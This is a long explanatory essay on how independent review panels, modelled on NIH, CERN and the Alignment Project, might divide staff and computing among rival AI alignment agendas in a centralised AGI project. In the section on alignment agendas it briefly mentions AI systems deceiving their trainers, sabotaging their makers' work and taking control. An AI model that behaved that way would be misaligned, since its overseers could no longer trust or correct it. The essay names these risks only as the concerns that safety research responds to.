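# Independent Scientific Review Panels for Dividing Resources among Rival AI Alignment Approaches

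## What a unified AI project would have to decide

An independent scientific review panel is a group of scientists who are not involved in a piece of research and judge it for whoever controls the resources. Government science agencies use such panels to choose among proposals, and some use them to decide which running projects should continue. A large AI project could use them too. If one organisation came to do most of the advanced AI development in one or several countries, someone inside it would have to choose which lines of safety research get staff and computers, and which ones end. No frontier AI developer appears to have given that choice to an outside panel, so most evidence on how such a panel would perform comes from other sciences and only partly applies to AI.

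### Alignment and its agendas

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot simply read off what a system will do in situations the training did not cover. An alignment agenda is a sustained research programme with its own theory of how to solve this problem. Arb Research lists dozens of agendas in its third annual review of technical AI safety, which its compilers call shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry.

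Four of these agendas show how widely the approaches differ. Iterative alignment adjusts a trained model by rewarding better outputs. Most large AI companies work this way, and Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do so "in some sense". Researchers in AI control assume that early powerful systems are already working against their makers, and look for ways to get useful work out of them while preventing sabotage. Reverse engineering means working out what each component of a trained network computes, so that researchers can predict how the model will act in untested situations. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals and agents are. Its proponents hope eventually to design systems that stay safe even when they reflect on and modify themselves.

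Much of the disagreement about which agenda will work comes from the agendas' different assumptions. According to Arb Research's review, iterative alignment assumes that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will not easily deceive their trainers at the first attempt. The review classifies iterative alignment as targeting the average case and the other three agendas as targeting the worst case. Someone who expects the average case will see little need for agent foundations, while someone who expects the worst case will doubt that rewarding good outputs addresses the problem at all.

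Researchers also mean different things by "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals: systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen social ills, and systems that do not pursue harmful goals of their own and take control. These ideals can conflict. Work that reduces a model's false statements serves the first two, but it also makes the model more competent, so a researcher worried about takeover may object to it. Jha and colleagues suggest separate pools of reviewers for work under different ideals, which would help with judging papers but not with weighing one pool's favourites against another's, as a unified project would have to do.

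Experiments can settle some narrow questions in such disputes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research. The larger question is harder to test because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about very advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, class this as a task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They say the same of dividing resources between research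 directions, which requires judging both whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole body of research is broad enough. They also expect people to keep dividing resources after AI agents have taken over much of the research, in a role they compare to a funding body's.

The field is less divided on what needs study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and reports a high level of expert agreement. The agreement is mostly on broad goals, such as better evaluations and methods of oversight that still work when AI systems do the overseeing. Experts who share these goals can still disagree about which team should get the next thousand processors.

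### From many funders to one

At present many organisations make these choices separately. AI companies pay for their own research, and governments and philanthropic foundations pay for much of the rest. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a grant of $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the AI Security Institute that now exceeds £27 million. The company's stated reason is that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable", and it wants outside teams to do work whose success does not depend on the methods that AI companies favour.

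A unified project would concentrate frontier AI development, the building of the most capable general-purpose systems, in a single national or international effort. It would replace separate funding decisions with one, so a single mistake could leave a good agenda unfunded. As a simplified example, suppose that *n* funders independently judge an agenda that would have succeeded, and each has probability *p* of rejecting it. The agenda goes unfunded only if all of them reject it, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is one half, that probability is one in sixteen with four funders and one in two with a single funder.

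Real funders read the same papers and often ask the same experts, so their decisions are not independent and the true figure is closer to *p*. A unified project might also judge better than any of today's funders, since it would see unpublished results from every team. And several funders will together pay for more bad ideas than one will. The argument for many funders therefore depends on missing the agenda that works being much worse than paying for several that do not. This is plausible in alignment, though less so as the sums grow.

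Outside funders might survive alongside a unified project, but they could rescue only some of the research it dropped. They could support a theorist in agent foundations, who needs a salary and colleagues. But if the project wrongly dropped research on the inner workings of the newest models, nobody outside could correct the error, because the project would hold the models. OpenAI makes a similar point about companies today, which it says are in a unique position to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power.

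*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power, engineers and access to advanced models. The project would do only safety research, and companies would continue to develop frontier models. Ho and colleagues worry that companies might refuse access to their models and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the places where AI is built. Both problems would be smaller in a unified project, because the models and the researchers would belong to the same organization. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, called for something much closer to a unified project, a "Manhattan Project-like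 program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites this call as one reason to plan for a centralized project.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out both sides of the dispute over whether centralising is a good idea. A single project would remove much of the pressure on Western developers to race one another at the expense of safety, and it could probably put more resources into guarding its models against theft. But China might respond by speeding up, and the project would be a more valuable target for thieves. A merger would also end the benefits of having rivals who inspect each other's systems, publish safety work to look responsible, and have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice.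 Forethought's tentative best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", chiefly because it concentrates power, but it presents the note as rough and the overall question as very unclear.

Two of its smaller points matter for how research is divided: fewer projects could mean less innovation, and teams inside a single project could still race one another. Rival alignment agendas would still compete within a unified project, but for shares of a single budget.

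### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse supposes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven safety features, including emergency pauses and a board with binding authority.

Her organisation chart shows how information would flow between the project's bodies, including a Safety and Alignment team. She divides this team into sub-teams for particular agendas. Her examples, neither of which she endorses, are Superalignment, an abandoned OpenAI programme that relied on automated researchers, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. She argues that each agenda the project decides to pursue should have its own team, because it is not clear "which,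 if any, will yield results". The teams would meet regularly to discuss their findings, and they could merge to pursue a single direction if it looked particularly promising.

Hastings-Woodhouse treats choosing research agendas as part of risk management, which she assigns to the board, the safety teams, the project's leadership and a Geopolitics Division that follows rival states. The division would presumably handle the decisions about international diplomacy that the same passage covers, leaving the other three to choose agendas. The risk monitoring team would have no part in the choice and would only estimate how dangerous the project has become, because she argues that mixing the two jobs can distort how people see the risk. For the period when AI systems do much of the research, the safety teams would list the agendas to pursue with the systems' help, as part of a plan that the board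 must approve.

The design does not explain how to divide resources among the teams. It names three parties to the decision but gives no rule for settling disagreements between them. One of the three is the safety teams, whose own agendas are competing. The rule of one team per agenda determines the number of teams but not their size, and equal shares would make little sense when one agenda needs a few mathematicians and another needs a large part of a data centre. The design also provides for mergers, but it has no test for when a direction is promising enough to justify one. Such a test matters because separate teams exist to pursue a range of approaches, and every merger narrows that range. Hastings-Woodhouse set out to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the omission is understandable, but a review panel might fill the gap.

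### The resources and the verdicts

A panel would help divide four resources. The first is researchers. A specialist in one agenda may take a long time to become useful in another. The second is computing power, for which alignment teams compete with each other and with the rest of the project, since processors running a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time. A panel that only divides alignment's share of the budget has no say over the size of that share.

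The project may have to ration access to its models even when it has plenty of processors to spare. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop tests for dangerous behaviour by sending queries to a model, but need its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to study its inner workings. Each additional team with access to the weights is another route by which they could leak. Ho and colleagues suggest that an older model will sometimes do instead.

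Time is the fourth resource. An agenda that needs six years is of little use to a project that will train a dangerous system in two, unless the project is willing to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep the option of waiting. The value of a slow agenda therefore depends partly on whether the project would pause, and an alignment panel would not make that decision.

For each agenda, a panel could decide to start it, expand it, continue it at its present size, merge it with another, or stop it. To start an agenda, the panel must judge work that has no results yet. To expand one, it must judge whether more people and processors would speed up the work, not just whether the work is good. Continuing is the easiest decision to make, but making it for every agenda leaves the division of resources unchanged. A merger avoids duplicated effort but removes an independent attempt at the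 problem.

A panel will find it hard to learn from its decisions to stop research agendas. If it ends an agenda that would have succeeded, a *false stop*, the team disperses and usually nobody finds out what it would have discovered. Wrongly expanding an agenda is easier to detect, because the project will eventually notice that it has spent a great deal for very little. When there are many funders, another one sometimes picks up a rejected idea and shows that rejecting it was a mistake. A unified project would lose most of that evidence, so its panel could make false stops for years while its record looked sound.

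Dividing resources among research agendas is separate from deciding whether a model is safe to train or use. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the board makes the safety decision by examining a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a particular model is acceptably low. If the board rejects the case, the project waits. A panel dividing resources cannot wait, because the staff and processors will be working on something next month whatever it decides. The panel also has to compare agendas with one another, so a weak agenda may deserve support if the alternatives are weaker, whereas the board should reject a weak safety case however poor the others are.

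The two decisions affect each other. A strict board would limit the harm from a badly chosen set of agendas, because the project would fail to produce a convincing safety case and would have to stop. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a safety assessment can look convincing and be wrong, particularly when its evidence shares the same assumptions and methods. A panel that cuts the project down to two or three similar agendas makes this error more likely, because the board could easily mistake several agreeing results for independent confirmation.

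There are four main positions on who should divide the resources. The first is that the panel should score the competing agendas and the scores should determine funding, much as the US National Institutes of Health long funded medical research. The second is that the panel should advise a manager who is responsible for the whole programme and makes the decision, as happens when NASA reviews ageing space missions. The third is that a programme director should have a budget and wide freedom to choose what to fund, on the model of the US defence research agency DARPA. The fourth, which can be combined with any of the others, is that part of the budget should be exempt from ranking, so that some work survives whatever the prevailing opinion of it. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether panels can recognise good research before the results are in, whether they give lower scores to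 risky or unfamiliar work, who could distort their judgement for their own benefit, and whether any panel can keep up with a technology that changes within months.

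## The case for letting the panel's ratings decide

The most direct way to use a review panel is to have it rate every agenda, then fund agendas in order of rating until the money or the processors run out. Someone would still sign the awards, but the ratings would determine most of them. Many parts of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, worked nearly this way until January 2026. NIH's reasons for moving away from this system matter to anyone who would copy it for AI.

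### Why supporters trust ratings

Supporters hold that specialists are the best judges of specialist work. A manager choosing between two ways of studying the inner workings of a model will usually ask researchers in that field, so the choice depends on expert opinion either way. A panel collects opinions from several experts, has the experts debate them, and records the result as a number.

Supporters of letting the panel's ratings decide also want the people who judge research to have no control over the money. An official who does both jobs can favour allies or a fashionable idea and call it a judgement of quality. US law requires NIH to review applications at two separate levels. According to NIH's *Peer Review Process*, scientists from outside the federal government make up most of each first-level panel, and the process is meant to be fair, timely and free of bias.

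Ratings also leave a record. In comments to NIH, the Society for Neuroscience (2026) argues that when the science and a funder's other aims favour different choices, outsiders should be able to see how the funder decided. Without the scores, Congress and the public would find it harder to tell when a funder had departed from its panel's view. Defenders of peer review want a strong presumption in favour of the panel's ranking, so that anyone who departs from it has to explain why, but few seem to want a fully automatic system. The society itself accepts that scores should not be the only basis for funding.

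This argument is stronger inside a unified project. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the competing safety teams and the project's leaders both help choose the agendas, and the leaders may be impatient to train the next model. If outside ratings decided instead, neither group could easily bias the choice.

### How NIH reviews an application

Suppose a biologist applies for an R01, NIH's main grant for projects that researchers design themselves. The Center for Scientific Review, which runs NIH's panels, sends the application to a *study section*, a panel that scores applications in one field. Most reviewers are academics who meet three times a year, according to *First-Level Peer Review*, a guide from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). A later edition gives the group's size as about 20. At least three members read the application closely and write critiques.

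Before the meeting, these assigned reviewers each give the application a preliminary score from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. They also rate it on separate criteria, which NIH has grouped since January 2025 into three factors: the importance of the research, its rigour and feasibility, and whether the team has the expertise and resources to do it. Reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit, as NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements* explains, so the overall score is not an average of these ratings, and an application can do very well overall despite a weakness in one criterion.

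NIH has placed one limit on this freedom by making the rating for importance cap the overall score. Bruce Reed, then acting director of the Center for Scientific Review, presents this in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (2026) as a response to an old complaint that reviewers cared too much about method and too little about whether the work was worth doing. His figures suggest the change had an effect. In applications from 2010 to 2013, the rating for method had more than twice the influence of the rating for significance. In the first round under the new rules, importance and rigour had nearly equal influence.

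A similar cap could cause problems in alignment, where researchers disagree most about which work is important. Under NIH's rule, a reviewer who saw little need for agent foundations could not give even the best work in that area a good overall score.

Panels normally discuss only the applications whose preliminary scores put them in the top half. The others receive written critiques but no final score. After the discussion, every member without a conflict of interest privately gives the application a whole-number score from 1 to 9. Most of them have only scanned it, and they can see the assigned reviewers' scores as they vote, so twenty votes contain much less information than twenty independent readings would.

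NIH averages the votes, rounds the mean to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. The resulting *impact score* runs from 10 (best) to 90. In NIAID's example, a mean of 1.34 rounds to 1.3, which gives a score of 13.

R01 applications usually also get a percentile, which is roughly the percentage of applications in the same study section that scored better. The NIH Center for Scientific Review calculates it using applications from the current round and the previous two. Percentiles make generous and strict panels comparable, and NIAID says they also counteract "priority score creep", reviewers' habit of giving better scores over time.

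The advisory council of the institute that would fund the project does the second level of review. Councils include scientists and members of the public. According to the University of Arizona's guidance for its applicants, councils consider the institute's priorities and its staff's advice along with the panel's scores. The institute's director then makes the decision.

About half of NIH's institutes and centres simplified funding decisions with a *payline*, a percentile cut-off. Lower percentiles are better, and these institutes funded nearly every application at or below the cut-off. NIAID used to explain that, with the payline at the 12th percentile, it automatically funded every R01 application ranked 12 or lower that had no administrative problem. The panel had no formal power over the money, but its vote decided the outcome for these applications.

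### A worked example

In this invented example, a study section of 20 members has reviewed 240 applications over three rounds. The three assigned reviewers give a new application preliminary scores of 2, 2 and 3, which is good enough for the panel to discuss it. In the final vote, three members give it a 1, twelve give it a 2 and five give it a 3. The scores total 42, so the mean is 2.1 and the impact score is 21. If 24 of the 240 applications have better scores, the application is at the 10th percentile, and an institute with a payline of 12 will fund it.

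Now suppose that four of the members who voted 2 had voted 3.

| | Original vote | Four members one point harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 12 and 5 | 3, 8 and 9 |
| Mean | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Impact score | 21 | 23 |
| Applications with better scores | 24 of 240 | 34 of 240 |
| Percentile | 10 | 14 |
| Payline of 12 | Funded | Not funded |

One assigned reviewer who sounds doubtful in the meeting could easily lead to a harsher vote, which could put an application below the cut-off. Any cut-off has this weakness, and it matters most when many good applications score close to the line. An NIH applicant who narrowly misses can revise the proposal and try again, but an alignment team that has lost its staff and processors may not be able to.

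Percentiles would also be a more serious problem for a unified project than they are for NIH. They treat the best tenth of proposals in one study section as equal to the best tenth in another. If a project had one panel for agent foundations and another for AI control, a common payline would fund the same share of proposals in each, regardless of how promising each field was. NIH can tolerate this because its institutes have separate budgets, so Congress and NIH's leaders have already made many of the large choices between fields. In a unified project, the panel's main job would be to choose between fields. A single panel for every agenda could make the comparison, but most of its members would be judging work outside their own specialty, which weakens the argument that specialists judge best.

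Having too few proposals is another difficulty. Under NIH's *Scoring System and Procedure* (2014), NIH calculates percentiles from a single study section only if that section has at least 25 R01 applications. Otherwise, NIH compares the applications with a wider pool. A project with a dozen agendas would have no wider pool.

A rating also doesn't determine how much an agenda should get. NIH applicants request a particular budget, which reviewers can comment on, so a cut-off score is enough to decide which applications get funded. But a unified project would have to decide whether AI control gets a tenth of the processors or a third. One solution would be to ask each team for a small basic plan and a list of possible additions, and have the panel rate each addition separately. The project could then fund the best-rated additions from all the teams until its resources ran out. Reviewers would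 have more work, and teams that expected their basic plan to be funded anyway would have an incentive to put their most attractive work in the additions.

### What NIH changed in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, NIH's Center for Scientific Review handled 77% of applications, and 23 institutes and centres reviewed the rest in their own offices. NIH announced in March 2025 that the Center would take over all first-level review, and by June it had done so. Reed's main reasons are cost and consistency, since the institutes' offices employed about half the review staff for less than a quarter of the applications. In *One Year Later*, Reed adds that panels can now group applications by science, regardless of which institute would pay for them, so each application competes against similar work. The Center is creating 52 new study sections to handle the load.

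Centralisation separated reviewing research from funding it more completely, because institutes no longer run reviews of research they may later fund. It also gave one office control over every panel's procedures. Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research* (2025) reported that NIH wanted to remove bias, but that the plan had raised fears of layoffs and political influence. 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, which opposes the changes, objects that the Center has since lost its own advisory council and can now change peer review drastically without outside advice. A unified project would have the same weakness from the start if a single office ran all its panels.

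NIH then told its institutes to stop relying on paylines, which had tied funding directly to scores, starting with the January 2026 council round. Under its unified funding strategy, institutes must consider the written reviews as well as the scores, along with health priorities, researchers' career stage, the geographic spread of grants and the rest of the work they fund. NIH argues that this will support a wider range of research and make it clearer to applicants that a score alone does not decide an award. However, applicants have lost some certainty. Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines* warns that even an application in the top 5% may not be funded.

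NIH also cut the share of applications that most panels discuss from about half to about a third after the government shutdown of autumn 2025 left a backlog. Applications in the middle third are now labeled "competitive but not discussed", and institutes can fund them even though the full panel has not debated them or given them a final score. NIH introduced this as an emergency measure, but its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends it to the January 2027 council round because applications have reached record numbers, with more than 35,000 under review.

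In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop reporting final scores and percentiles (*Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, 2026). Panels would still vote and NIH would still calculate the scores, but applicants, funding staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would see only one of three labels: "most competitive" for the top quarter of applications, "competitive" for the second quarter, and "not discussed" for the rest. The written critiques and the assigned reviewers' ratings of each factor would remain available.

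### The dispute over hiding scores

NIH mainly argues that scores are estimates, too imprecise to separate applications of similar quality. It says that the final number draws attention away from the written reviews, which contain more information. Without that number, staff would have to use their own expertise and consider the whole body of research they fund. NIH also notes that other federal funders, including the National Science Foundation, don't use such scores. *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) explains that NIH made the categories large so that they would not be used as paylines.

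The Society for Neuroscience replies that panels would become little more than an "eligibility screen", with administrators choosing freely among the applications that pass. It grants that scores may not distinguish two applications ranked next to each other, but says they can still show an important difference between the top and bottom of a group. It also says the proposal conflicts with NIH's own instruction to consider peer review in its entirety. The society complains that NIH has not released the studies and data its working group used, or said how it would measure the effects of the change.

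Other critics focus on what staff and applicants would do without the numbers. In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) predicts that staff would build unrecorded "shadow rankings" from the written critiques. Applicants labelled "competitive" would not know whether they had narrowly missed funding or needed to start again. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) also opposes the change. In an older report on how panels rate applications, NIH wanted funding staff to have as much useful information as possible.

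The critics have the stronger argument, although NIH is right about precision. In the worked example, a few votes moved an application from the 10th percentile to the 14th, so those two results are not clearly different. Large categories still have this problem, because applications at the 25th and 26th percentiles would receive different labels. They also hide the difference between the 2nd percentile and the 24th, which is much more likely to be real. In the 2025 financial year, NIH funded only about 13% of applications. At that rate, nearly half of the top category would go unfunded even if every grant came from it, and staff would choose among the applications in that category without knowing how the panel had ranked them.

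A panel can allow for imprecision in its scores without hiding anything. FASEB, a federation of American biological societies, suggests reporting the categories next to the scores and keeping a record that auditors can check. The Open Research Funders Group's *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) recommends publishing the uncertainty in each score, experimenting with lotteries and testing any change on a small scale first. A unified project could easily publish the uncertainty by showing how widely the votes on each agenda were spread. A mean of 4 can come from a panel of lukewarm reviewers or from one where half the members think an agenda is essential and half think it is useless, and the two cases call for different decisions.

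The consultation closed on 13 October 2026. NIH promised to publish an analysis of the responses and use them in its final recommendation, but it appears to have released neither an analysis nor a decision by 1 December.

NIH may already be relying less on its panels' ratings. In the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a biomedical scientist who reviews for NIH, discusses one study section whose applications came up for funding in the 2026 financial year. The blogger remembers many excellent proposals that NIH did not fund, and believes that some of those it did fund cannot have had outstanding scores. The year before, the percentile up to which NIH funded nearly every application had fallen from about the 9th to the 4th. This account rests on one reviewer's memory, and the blogger never saw the final scores. Low funding and outside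 interference could also explain part of the pattern, since other parts of government have held up awards that NIH had approved, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026).

DrugMonkey also argues that few reviewers score each quality in isolation. They decide whether they want an application to succeed and shade their scores to match. If scores matter less and staff give more weight to written comments, reviewers can slant those instead, for example by praising whatever the current leadership is known to like. Reviewers in a unified project could likewise learn to write what its leaders want to read. If they did, removing the numbers would make the panel's advice less honest as well as less precise.

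NIH has not shown that paylines led to worse research. It could investigate this by comparing the results of the institutes and centres that used paylines, about half of the total, with the results of those that did not. The comparison would have to account for the different kinds of science they fund, but it would be more informative than the general arguments on either side. The request for comments contains no such comparison, so NIH's change of policy is only weak evidence against letting ratings decide.

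### The Alignment Project

The closest thing to a study section in alignment is the selection process of the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The fund shortlisted 101 of them and supported 60, about one in thirteen. With £27 million in total, the average was around £450,000 a project, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

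Applicants began with a short expression of interest. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver with the resources it requests. Most of these resemble NIH's three factors, but the actionable criterion differs because it requires tangible outputs that could affect real AI systems or policy. This has not excluded highly theoretical work, since the successful projects include mathematics and learning theory.

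Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full application, with a Research Sponsor helping to improve the plan and the budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the application, and the rules required the final panel to be independent of the sponsors. Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed, so it makes sense for somebody else to judge it. NIH keeps a similar separation. Its funding staff advise applicants and may attend the panel's meeting, but NIAID notes that they do not take part in it.

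A unified project could copy this arrangement. NIAID warns applicants that typing errors and inconsistencies can hurt their scores, and a panel that reads only documents will tend to reward teams that are good at writing them. A small team with a new agenda and no experience with review panels would gain most from a sponsor. However, the best-qualified sponsors would often be researchers on rival teams.

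The Alignment Project does not strictly follow the view that the panel's ratings should decide. Each of its funders may review and score the full applications by its own criteria, so no single ranking determines every grant. This gives an unusual proposal more than one chance. A single project with one budget could do the same only by deliberately creating several judges.

The variety of the winners shows how hard the comparisons are. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit designing an AI system with as little agency as possible. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A third went to physicists at Stanford who are working to make the outcome of training more predictable. Three reviewers are unlikely to have specialist knowledge of all these subjects. The field is also small enough for roles to overlap. Yoshua Bengio,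 who founded LawZero, is one of the expert advisers who UK AISI says guide the fund's research focus. That role does not imply that he helped choose the grants, but a unified project would draw its reviewers from the same small group.

A second round would have shown whether the fund could learn from its first choices. When AISI announced the grants, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. It is too early to know whether the 60 projects will succeed, so the fund has shown that a panel can choose among many alignment proposals, but not that it chooses well.

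The fund's task was also easier than a unified project's would be. It gave grants to outside researchers and never had to compare teams inside one organisation. Rejected applicants could take their ideas to another funder, and a grant to one team did not take away processors that another was already using. A unified project's panel would often judge established teams and might have to recommend closing one. The Alignment Project is open to universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic help fund it, but they themselves divide resources among their own alignment teams.

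## The case for a panel that advises while managers decide

Supporters of an advisory panel agree that specialists are the best judges of scientific merit, but they don't think merit alone can settle which projects to fund. The choice among good projects also depends on what each would cost, how it fits the organisation's plans, and whether the projects together cover a wide enough range of research. Scientists have no special expertise in cost or institutional strategy, and a specialist in one field may be a poor judge of the balance between fields.

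Supporters also want someone to answer for the result. A government or a board can question a director about a badly chosen programme and replace them if the answers are poor, but it can do little to part-time reviewers who have gone back to their universities. In a unified project, managers would know things that reviewers might not, such as when the next large training run starts and how many people the project can trust with a model's weights. A reviewer could give top marks to a plan that needs the newest model for six months without knowing that another team has already booked it.

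CERN and NASA both use panels as advisers. Both organisations choose among a few large programmes that run for years. A unified project's choices would be closer to theirs than to NIH's, which chooses among tens of thousands of grant applications.

### How CERN chooses experiments

A group that wants to run an experiment at CERN can outline its idea in an expression of interest or a letter of intent before writing a full proposal. CERN's *Submission of Documents to the SPSC* lists all three among the documents that groups may send to the SPS and PS Experiments Committee (SPSC). The committee, named after two CERN accelerators, reviews experiments that fire a particle beam at a fixed target.

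Under CERN's *SPSC Review Procedure*, a team of referees reviews each proposal, meets regularly with the group behind it and reports to the committee. Each approved experiment also has referees, and once a year its researchers submit a written status report and give a talk at an open session.

An NIH study section mostly judges a written application, whereas CERN's referees can raise a problem with a group, wait a few months and see whether the group has solved it. CERN's approach would suit alignment research, where it is often hard to tell from a written plan whether a method works. The drawback is that referees who spend a year with a team may grow fond of it.

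Some of the managers the committee advises also choose its members or sit on it themselves. According to CERN's *Membership Criteria*, the Director for Research appoints the chair and about 14 other experts, initially for two years. The Director-General and several other senior managers are members because of the jobs they hold. They hear the scientific arguments firsthand, though their presence may make some members less frank.

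The committee makes recommendations, and the Research Board, chaired by the Director-General, decides. The board's members include the directors responsible for research, accelerators and finance, the heads of several departments, and the chairs of the experiment committees. A committee's chair can therefore object if managers misrepresent its advice, but most board members run parts of the laboratory.

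The board can approve an experiment without promising to pay for it. CERN (2007) recorded in its June minutes that the board had approved two experiments on condition that the directorate found the resources. The Director-General then reported that the directorate had found the resources for both to run in 2007. One of them, NA62, later occupied the hall that three new proposals competed for.

Panels still have a role after a project is approved. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), independent experts compare each experiment's progress with milestones set when it was approved. Wells (2022), in *Governance of LHC collaborations*, explains that they report any departures to the experiment, CERN's managers and its funding agencies, so that someone can act. A unified project could set similar milestones when it starts an alignment agenda. They would be harder to write because nobody knows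 when a theory of how models form goals should be ready, whereas engineers know roughly how long a magnet should take.

### One hall and three experiments

ECN3 is an underground hall at CERN that can take very intense proton beams. The NA62 experiment had approval to use it until a long shutdown of the accelerators (LS3), and by 2022 three groups wanted to use it afterwards. *What experiment to run in ECN3 after LS3?* (Bernhard and Gatignon, 2023) describes what each group hoped to do.

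SHiP would fire the full beam into a massive target and look for unknown particles that interact so feebly with ordinary matter that earlier experiments could have missed them. Bernhard and Gatignon thought finding dark matter this way would be by far the most important result ECN3 could produce. They also called SHiP very expensive, with "a high risk of finding nothing". To reduce that risk, SHiP's designers added a detector that would record thousands of interactions of tau neutrinos, known particles that physicists have rarely observed.

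HIKE would study kaons, short-lived particles that occasionally decay in very rare ways. Established theory predicts the rates of these decays precisely, so a clear departure would point to new physics. HIKE hoped to measure the rate of one important decay to within about 5%, compared with the 15 to 20% NA62 expected. SHADOWS, a smaller detector beside HIKE's beam, would look for some of the same hidden particles as SHiP. Bernhard and Gatignon estimated that HIKE and SHADOWS together would typically be 10 to 100 times less sensitive to them than SHiP. SHADOWS could run alongside HIKE, but SHiP needed the hall to itself.

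The contest took years. SHiP's team first proposed the experiment in 2013 for a new cavern that proved too expensive, then redesigned it for ECN3. SHADOWS submitted its expression of interest in January 2022 (SHADOWS Collaboration, 2023). The timetable of CERN's *147th Meeting of the SPSC* (2022) lists talks on the letters of intent for all three experiments in November 2022. SHADOWS submitted its full proposal in August 2023, and the SHiP Collaboration submitted *BDF/SHiP at the ECN3 high-intensity beam facility* (2023) on 31 October.

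Before the committees made their recommendations, CERN's Physics Beyond Colliders study group helped all three teams with technical problems and compared the options. Its report, *Post-LS3 Experimental Options in ECN3* (2023), estimates the detectors at 51 million Swiss francs for SHiP, 27 million francs for HIKE and 12 million euros for SHADOWS. The target and its surroundings would cost about the same for SHiP as for HIKE and SHADOWS together. SHiP's detector would cost more than the other two combined, but the detector estimates were uncertain by 10 to 30%, so cost alone was unlikely to decide the choice.

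The study group concluded that the choice would depend on the relative weights given to precise kaon measurements, the search for hidden particles and the new neutrino measurements. Whoever sets those weights can therefore decide which option wins, even when everyone agrees on the science. In an invented example, one option scores 9 out of 10 for finding hidden particles and 5 for measuring kaons, while the other scores 5 and 9. If each goal gets a weight of 0.5, both options total 7. If hidden particles get 0.6 and kaons get 0.4, the first option wins by 7.4 to 6.6.

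CERN's Research Board chose SHiP on 6 March 2024. Joachim Mnich, the director for research and computing, said in CERN Courier's *SHiP to chart hidden sector* (2024) that the scientific committees had ranked SHiP and HIKE/SHADOWS equally on their science. He said that a decision was still necessary and that SHiP was "a strategic choice for CERN".

CERN's *A clear sign for mark matter searches* gives some of the reasoning. SHiP could explore a range of masses that no other accelerator experiment using existing facilities could reach in the coming decade. It would also collect about a hundred times more tau neutrino interactions than any other experiment, although a facility proposed for the LHC could detect them on a comparable scale. These reasons are as much scientific as strategic. The board seems to have given more weight to doing what no other laboratory could, which the committees could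 have assessed if asked.

Mnich's remark is the main evidence that the committees ranked the proposals equally, and he sat on the board that chose between them. According to the announcement, both the SPSC and the Scientific Policy Committee attested to the excellent quality of each physics case, which fits his account but does not establish an exact tie. A manager who has just chosen between two proposals also has some reason to describe them as equal, since this makes the decision less disappointing for the losing team.

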